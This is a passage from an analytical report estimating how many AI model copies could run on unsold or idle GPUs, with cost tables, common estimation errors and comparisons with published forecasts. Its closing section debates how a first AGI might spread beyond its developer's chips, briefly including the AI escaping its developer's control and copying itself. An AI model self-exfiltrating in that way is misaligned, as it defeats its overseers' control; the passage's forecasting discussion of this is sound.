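| Assembly share | 9,000 to 40,500 | 180,000 to 342,000 |
| Copies per H100-equivalent | 9,000 to 90,000 | 115,000 to 1.15 million |

The size of the short-term rental market matters most to an outsider's estimate. Its high value is 29 times its low value, and better chip-sales data wouldn't narrow the range much, because most of the uncertainty is about contract terms. If a few large clouds published how many GPUs they rent out for less than three months, that would improve the estimate more than any new research on chips.

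The number of copies per chip and the idle share matter most in the laboratory's column, and about equally. Outsiders have to guess both, but a laboratory knows which model it wants to run and can measure its own idle time.

The definition of a copy can change the result more than any of these inputs except the size of the short-term market. In AA-AgentPerf, for example, each GB300 could serve 57.5 agents, about 16 times the 3.6 per B200 used here. Its contexts were much shorter, at 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and about 27,000 on average, according to NVIDIA. If the rented chips could run 16 times as many copies on average, the late-2026 estimate would be about 360,000. Small models raise such totals much further, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents on cheap ones. A total is therefore hard to interpret without a model size, context length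 and speed.

### What the copies would cost

The $5 price in the opening example matches Ornn's B200 index in late April 2026 but may be too low for the end of the year. At the $9.52 that EconoTimes reported on 28 November, the 100,000 B200s would cost $22.8 million a day, or $63 a day per copy. It is unclear what that price is based on, so it is better used to test the budget than as a best estimate.

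| | At $5 per GPU-hour | At $9.52 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, per hour | $1.38 | $2.63 |
| 22,500 copies, per day | $0.7 million | $1.4 million |
| 362,500 copies, per day | $12 million | $22.8 million |
| 362,500 copies, per year | $4.4 billion | $8.3 billion |

Customers with older contracts probably pay much less. The short seller Jim Chanos calculated that CoreWeave's annualised revenue was $9.2 million per active megawatt, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). A megawatt can power about 480 GB300s, so that is about $2.20 per GPU-hour. The comparison is rough because CoreWeave also has older GPUs that need less power. But a newcomer who estimates costs from a cloud company's total revenue could easily budget less than half the cost of new capacity.

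### Whether the purchase would use up the market

The cost calculation assumes that the buyer can get 100,000 B200s without changing their price. The middle estimate for late 2026 is 45,000 unsold H100-equivalents worldwide. If half of that computing power comes from Blackwell chips, it equals about 9,800 B200s, less than a tenth of the order.

Even a slack market would have only about 49,000 GPUs for this buyer. In the tight market, using the high values for both the pool and the unsold share raises the number to about 95,000, which is still slightly too few. So although the arithmetic allows 362,500 copies, the buyer probably could not buy enough unsold GPUs to run them.

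To fill the order from short-term rental, the buyer would need about half of all Blackwell chips in that segment, including those already in use. Most would have to come from other customers, so they would count as displaceable capacity.

Prices would very likely rise long before the buyer had finished. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times. That is a combined increase of 37.5%, and it happened without any known customer trying to buy up the short-term market. The same increase would take the B200 from $5 to about $6.90 an hour and the daily bill from $12 million to $16.5 million. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published how rental prices respond to a single order of this size.

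To run the 22,500 copies in the middle estimate, a buyer would have to rent every complete group of unsold GPUs in the world. A buyer who wants a few hundred copies can reasonably treat the price as fixed, but one who wants 10,000 would take more than a fifth of all the unsold GPUs and should expect to pay more for the last ones than for the first.

### Common errors and how to spot them

The last column shows how each error would change the late-2026 estimate of 22,500 copies, except where it names another case.

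| Error | How it shows in a result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting idle time as unsold | A large spare share while providers say they are sold out | Using DeepSeek's 18% instead of 5% gives 81,000 copies |
| Using peak arithmetic for memory-limited work | The same number of copies per H100-equivalent on every chip | Eight H100s appear to run 13 copies of a model that doesn't fit on them |
| Counting the same GPUs at several resellers | Listings that disappear together when a customer rents one of them | Counting every GPU three times gives 67,500 copies |
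| Treating a momentary reading as lasting | A total that changes greatly with the hour or week of the test | A laboratory's night-time count is 576,000, but it has almost nothing free at the daily peak |
| Using an old fleet total | A fleet that stays the same size while chip sales grow | Using 15 million chips sold instead of 53 million gives about 6,400 copies |

Applying the idle share to all the world's chips makes the idle-time error much worse. The world may have 42 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2026, and 18% of that is about 7.6 million. With the same assembly share, these could run 3.8 million copies, nearly 170 times the middle estimate, but most of those GPUs aren't for rent.

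Comparing the H100 with the H200 is one way to check for the peak-arithmetic error. The two chips have the same peak speed, so a method that uses only peak speed gives the same number of copies for both. In the main example, however, eight H200s can hold six copies and eight H100s can't hold any. The error also grows as the fleet changes. By Li's growth figures, a correct count from mid-2025 that was updated using peak computing power would have been about 43% too low a year later.

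Double counting is harder to detect from outside. The October sample of advertised H100 prices had 36 listings from 34 providers, according to EconoTimes, but some of those providers may offer GPUs that belong to another company on the list. A tester can rent a machine through one seller and check whether the others' stock falls, or ask each seller which data centre the machine is in. If neither is possible, the largest single listing for each location is a safer minimum than the sum of all listings there.

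Even a good source's fleet total can be out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Using that number in December would leave out most of the chips in the extrapolated total.

Market data goes out of date faster than fleet totals. Ornn's B200 price rose 114% in six weeks, according to Tunguz (2026), so a cost estimate from early March would have been badly wrong by late April. For copies that must run all week, the estimate should use the smallest number of GPUs free at any time during that week.

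## Checking the result against published counts of AI copies

Published estimates of how many AI copies could run at once range from about 100,000 to 22 billion. The middle estimates above, 22,500 copies on the world's unsold GPUs and 288,000 in one laboratory's idle time, are far below most of them, mainly because the published figures cover chips that are already in use or not yet built. The published figures also assume different models, speeds and definitions of a copy.

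### Reusing the chips that trained the model

A company that trains a model on a large cluster can later run it on the same cluster. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power used to create it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

This method divides the number of operations in the training run by the number one copy needs each second. Suppose the training run takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, one of the lower estimates for a human brain. The same amount of computation could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year. If training took 100 days, the cluster could run more than a billion copies at once for another 100 days.

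No existing cluster could perform 10³⁰ operations in 100 days. That would take about 290 million H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, about seven times the extrapolated world stock at the end of 2026.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the method to GPT-4. He estimated that its training cluster performed 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and that GPT-4 needed 10¹² operations per token, so the cluster could produce 3 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

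Davidson expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each generation. If a new model has 10 times as many parameters and learns from 10 times as much data, training it takes 100 times as much computing power, but running it takes only 10 times as much per token. The cluster used to train GPT-5 could therefore run 3 million copies, and the one used to train GPT-6 could run 30 million.

His figures imply about 400 tokens a second for each H100-equivalent, compared with 35 in the main estimate. His rate is higher partly because he counted only arithmetic and left out the time GPUs spend reading weights and caches from memory.

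Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies might run the equivalent of 100 million people, each thinking at 100 tokens a minute. He reached this larger number by assuming that the cost per token stays flat as models improve, and pointed out that GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a training cluster from about 2027 could run "millions of instances" at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on how fast current models read and write, but didn't show how he calculated the number of instances.

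The amount of computation assumed per token can greatly change the estimated number of copies. Suppose a company completes a 100-day training run in 2030 that uses 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. The table gives four ways to estimate how many copies the company could run. Except in the brain-based row, each copy produces about 13 tokens, or 10 words, a second.

| Assumption about running costs | Copies in 2030 |
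|---|---|
| Cost per token rises as fast as training compute, starting from GPT-3 | 7,800 |
| The company has 102 million H100-equivalents, each 100 times slower than an H100 running GPT-4 | 20 million |
| Each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the brain | 23 million |
| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level, and OpenAI's 2024 output grows in line with training compute | 6.4 billion |

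The lowest figure is implausible because it requires the company to train a much larger model on no more text than GPT-3. The highest requires 10,000 times as much training without increasing running costs. The two middle figures are close partly by chance, since they come from unrelated assumptions. All four also depend on a token from the model being worth as much as a token of human thought. If the model needed 10 times as many tokens to do the same work, it could replace only a tenth as many people.

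### OpenAI's digital workers and the brain comparison

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks AI could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate was based on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, the 44% of OpenAI's computing power that probably went to running models.

Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens per day in two ways. The chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate came from usage data. ChatGPT probably sent 4 billion messages a day, at an assumed 4,000 tokens each, and other software that used OpenAI's models added perhaps a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two methods gave a middle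 value of 19 trillion.

A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, OpenAI had about 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which works out to 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a full day's work. By this second measure, OpenAI had 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers. The estimate of 7 million combines the two approaches.

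Dividing the same computing power by that of a human brain gives a much lower number. OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day equal about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, that is about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000 workers. It calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate of 7 million is only about 70 times larger than 100,000.

The brain method gives such a low number because it assumes that human thought takes a very large amount of computation. A person who gets through 240,000 tokens in eight hours thinks at about 8 tokens a second, so a brain would use about 120 trillion operations per token. If OpenAI's chips produced 19 trillion tokens a day, GPT-5 needed about 500 billion operations per token, so the brain would use about 230 times as many.

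The brain method also compares chips with brains that run all day, whereas the token method counts people who work eight-hour days. This triples the gap, making the token method's 80 million workers nearly 700 times the brain method's 116,000 brains. Allowing for the extra tokens GPT-5 needs to complete a task reduces the 80 million to 7 million, still about 60 times the brain method's figure.

The token method is the better guide to what OpenAI could run, because it is based on what it takes to run an actual model. The brain figure may be useful for a future system that needs as much arithmetic as a brain, but even then it is very uncertain. Assuming 10¹⁴ operations a second instead of 10¹⁵ would raise the result from 116,000 to more than a million.

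A digital worker in this estimate runs at about the same speed as a copy in the main estimate. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day among 7 million workers gives each about 31 tokens a second, compared with 35 for a copy. But Epoch AI's numbers imply about 13 copies per H100-equivalent at that speed, while the main estimate uses one. Much of the difference probably comes from context length, since most ChatGPT conversations are far shorter than 262,144 tokens.

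### The AI 2027 forecast

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) used memory and bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed to calculate how many copies one company could run. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean expected the leading company to be running about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of that year, using 6% of its computing power.

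The forecast's summary and detailed table don't fully agree. The summary gives 1 million copies, each producing 500 words a second, while the table gives 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second. At three-quarters of a word per token, the total output in the summary is about 2.6 times that in the table.

Dean assumes the company designs its own chip for running models, with 17.8 TB of memory and the peak computing power of 100 H100s. A model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 5 TB at half a byte per parameter. Dean sets aside another 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches. That is enough for 440 copies with contexts of 20,000 tokens, at about 25 GB of cache per copy. In the main example, each copy needs only 18.4 GB of cache despite a much longer context, because the cache stores far less data per token.

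The operator can run fewer copies at a higher speed. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If the operator instead spread each instance over 10 chips and ran only 10 copies on it, the same thousand chips could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The slower arrangement would produce about 15 times as many tokens in total.

Dean's hardware forecast has held up well so far. It gave 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, when about 20 million had been sold and 16 million were probably in operation. For the end of 2026, it gave 40 million, close to the extrapolated 42 million in operation. The scenario's assumptions about AI progress are much more speculative. The leading company's best model shrinks from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027 while becoming vastly more intelligent than a person.

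### Counting agents from memory shipments

Li and Bye estimated how many agents could run on the chips produced from 2025 to 2027. They converted projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into GB300-equivalents and multiplied by the number of agents each GPU could run. Each agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so it is close to a copy.

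With the most capable models, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so the estimate equals about 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion.

The DeepSeek figure can help test the conversion. Wccftech reported 57.5 DeepSeek agents per GB300 in the AA-AgentPerf benchmark. If Li and Bye used a similar number, their hardware total would be about 33 million GB300-equivalents, and the most capable models would run about one to five agents per GPU. The main example's 3.6 copies per B200 falls within that range. If a GB300 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, as a B200 does, the range becomes 0.4 to 2.2 agents per H100-equivalent. The main estimate has a range of 0.4 to 4, with a middle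 value of 1. This agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the guess that Li and Bye used a number close to the benchmark result.

Even if manufacturers make all these chips, many may not be running by the end of 2027. At about 480 GPUs per megawatt, 33 million GB300s would need 69 gigawatts, more than the 62 gigawatts Dean forecast for all AI data centres by then. Li and Bye also warn that data-centre construction could delay the hardware.

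Customers may not need so many agents either. If only a fifth of the capacity earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold each year. Prices could fall enough to close the gap, but if demand didn't keep up, some capacity would sit unused, which Li and Bye consider possible.

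*Does U.S. have enough AI capacity for agents?* summarises an even larger estimate by the bank Barclays. Barclays expected about 16 million AI chips to be online in 2025, with roughly 20% of them potentially available for agents, and estimated that they could support 1.5 billion to 22 billion agents. Most of that 20% was running chatbots, so agents would have to displace the chatbots to use those chips, which Barclays expected to happen eventually.

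Barclays' range works out to about 470 to 6,900 agents per chip. Even the low end is eight times the 57.5 that a GB300 could serve with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and most chips in 2025 were slower than a GB300. Barclays probably counted agents that work only occasionally or that use much smaller models.

### What remains when only spare capacity counts

The last column of the table applies the earlier middle estimates of spare capacity to each published figure. For one company's fleet, 6% is idle and 80% of that is in usable groups, so 4.8% of the fleet is usable spare capacity. For the world, the 22,500 H100-equivalents that are unsold and in usable groups are about 0.05% of the 42 million in operation. Each row keeps its own assumptions about the model, speed and chips.

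| Estimate | Chips it counts | How it converts them | What it calls a copy | Published count | Spare capacity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Training cluster of the first human-level AI | Training compute divided by running cost | One human-level AI running for a year | Several hundred million | 14 million for every 300 million |
| Davidson | GPT-4's training cluster | Arithmetic per token | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 | 14,000 |
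| Aschenbrenner | AI companies' future fleets | Flat cost per token | A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute | 100 million | 4.8 million |
| Amodei | Training cluster of about 2027 | Not stated | An instance at 10–100 times human speed | Millions | 48,000 for every million |
| Dean | 6% of the leading company's fleet, late 2027 | Memory and bandwidth | An AI at 50 times human thinking speed | 1 million | 800,000 |
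| Epoch AI, tokens | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | Tokens per working day | One digital worker | 7 million | 760,000 |
| Epoch AI, brain | Same | 10¹⁵ operations a second | One brain | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| Barclays | 20% of the world's AI chips, 2025 | A range of models | An agent, probably not always active | 1.5–22 billion | 4–59 million |
| Li and Bye, best models | Chips made in 2025–2027 | Agents per GB300 | One continuous session | 33–167 million | 18,000–90,000 |
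| Li and Bye, DeepSeek | Same | Same | Same | 1.9 billion | 1 million |

Li and Bye's estimate for the best models shrinks by the largest percentage, because an outsider can rent only a tiny share of the world's chips. The reduced estimate is close to the main estimate of 22,500 copies. This suggests that the number of copies per chip is reasonable, but it doesn't confirm the guesses about unsold capacity, since both results use them.

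Dean's figure hardly changes because it already covers only a small part of one company's fleet, but that part isn't spare in the scenario because the company reserves it for AI research. Karnofsky, Davidson and Amodei mostly counted displaceable capacity, since a training cluster isn't spare while training continues.

### How much work a copy represents

The number of workers one copy equals depends on how human work is converted into tokens. A copy that produces 35 tokens a second generates about 3 million tokens a day. Aschenbrenner assumes a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, which makes the copy equal to 63 people working eight-hour days. Epoch AI's figure for human thought gives about 13 people, and its figures from software tasks give 0.4 to 4.

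01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) uses a stricter definition. A digital employee must work independently for eight hours a day, five days a week, with only a rough description of what its manager wants. A chatbot session that mostly waits for the next command wouldn't qualify, although it might appear in a count of open agents.

Each additional copy may contribute less than the one before, so the number of copies doesn't measure output. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of equally fast copies can finish it more than 10 times as fast as one copy could. Dean expected increasingly diminishing returns from adding copies in AI research, and kept them to 6% of the company's computing power because a larger share would leave too little for experiments. The quality of the work also limits output, and running more copies of the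 same model won't necessarily improve that quality. In November 2026, Epoch AI published tests of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

### Whether the first systems would stay on their developer's chips

Estimates based on a training cluster assume that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any professional's work, would run only on its developer's chips. Critics think it would be running on most of the world's AI chips within months.

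The critics mainly argue that an AGI able to do any remote job would earn far more per rented GPU than other software, so its developer could outbid every other cloud customer and use the profits to rent more. If two companies had AGI, they would bid against each other, but the GPUs would run AGI whichever company won. AGI could also spread if someone stole its weights, if competitors developed their own version, or if it escaped its developer's control and copied itself.

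Defenders of the assumption reply that rival companies and governments would compete for the same chips, and that governments might, for security reasons, restrict where an AGI could run. They add that long contracts would keep many GPUs with their current users, and that the developer would need time to find customers and earn the money for more GPUs. They expect only a few companies to be close behind the developer, which might double or triple the number of copies. They also think a system barely capable enough to count as AGI would be less likely to escape than a far more intelligent one.

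The two sides disagree about how much a pause in AI progress would matter. Defenders expect that technical limits, government action or a war that disrupted chip production could keep AI near human level for years. Critics answer that none of these would necessarily stop people from running an existing model on existing chips, and that a war would give countries more reason to steal the model. A government pause could slow the spread if it also covered competitors and restricted how models are used, but a pause only on training new models wouldn't.

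For a large laboratory in late 2026, the dispute is over a factor of seven at most, the ratio of the world's 42 million H100-equivalents to the laboratory's 6 million. The factor was larger a year earlier, when Epoch AI put OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million, roughly a tenth of the chips in operation. It would also be larger for an estimate that counts only one training cluster.

Contract terms make an immediate takeover unlikely. Suppose the developer outbids everyone for the 0.9 million H100-equivalents that may be in short-term rental, and that other customers hold another 8 million on two-year contracts that expire at an even rate. About 333,000 of those would become available each month. After one month, the developer would have added about 1.2 million to its 6 million. After a year, it would have added about 5 million, even without buying new chips.

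The developer could go faster by paying owners to move their own work elsewhere, as the SpaceX deal shows, or by buying out other customers' contracts. But owners that want the chips for their own AI might refuse any realistic price. So the developer would probably depend mostly on its own chips for the first few months, then expand well beyond them within about a year if nobody stopped it.

Theft could give others the model much sooner, but they would still need suitable GPUs to run it. Home computers don't have enough fast memory for a trillion-parameter language model, and ordinary internet connections are far too slow to combine them into a useful substitute. Some critics would count all the world's computing power, including home computers, which might make sense for a future AI with a very different design.
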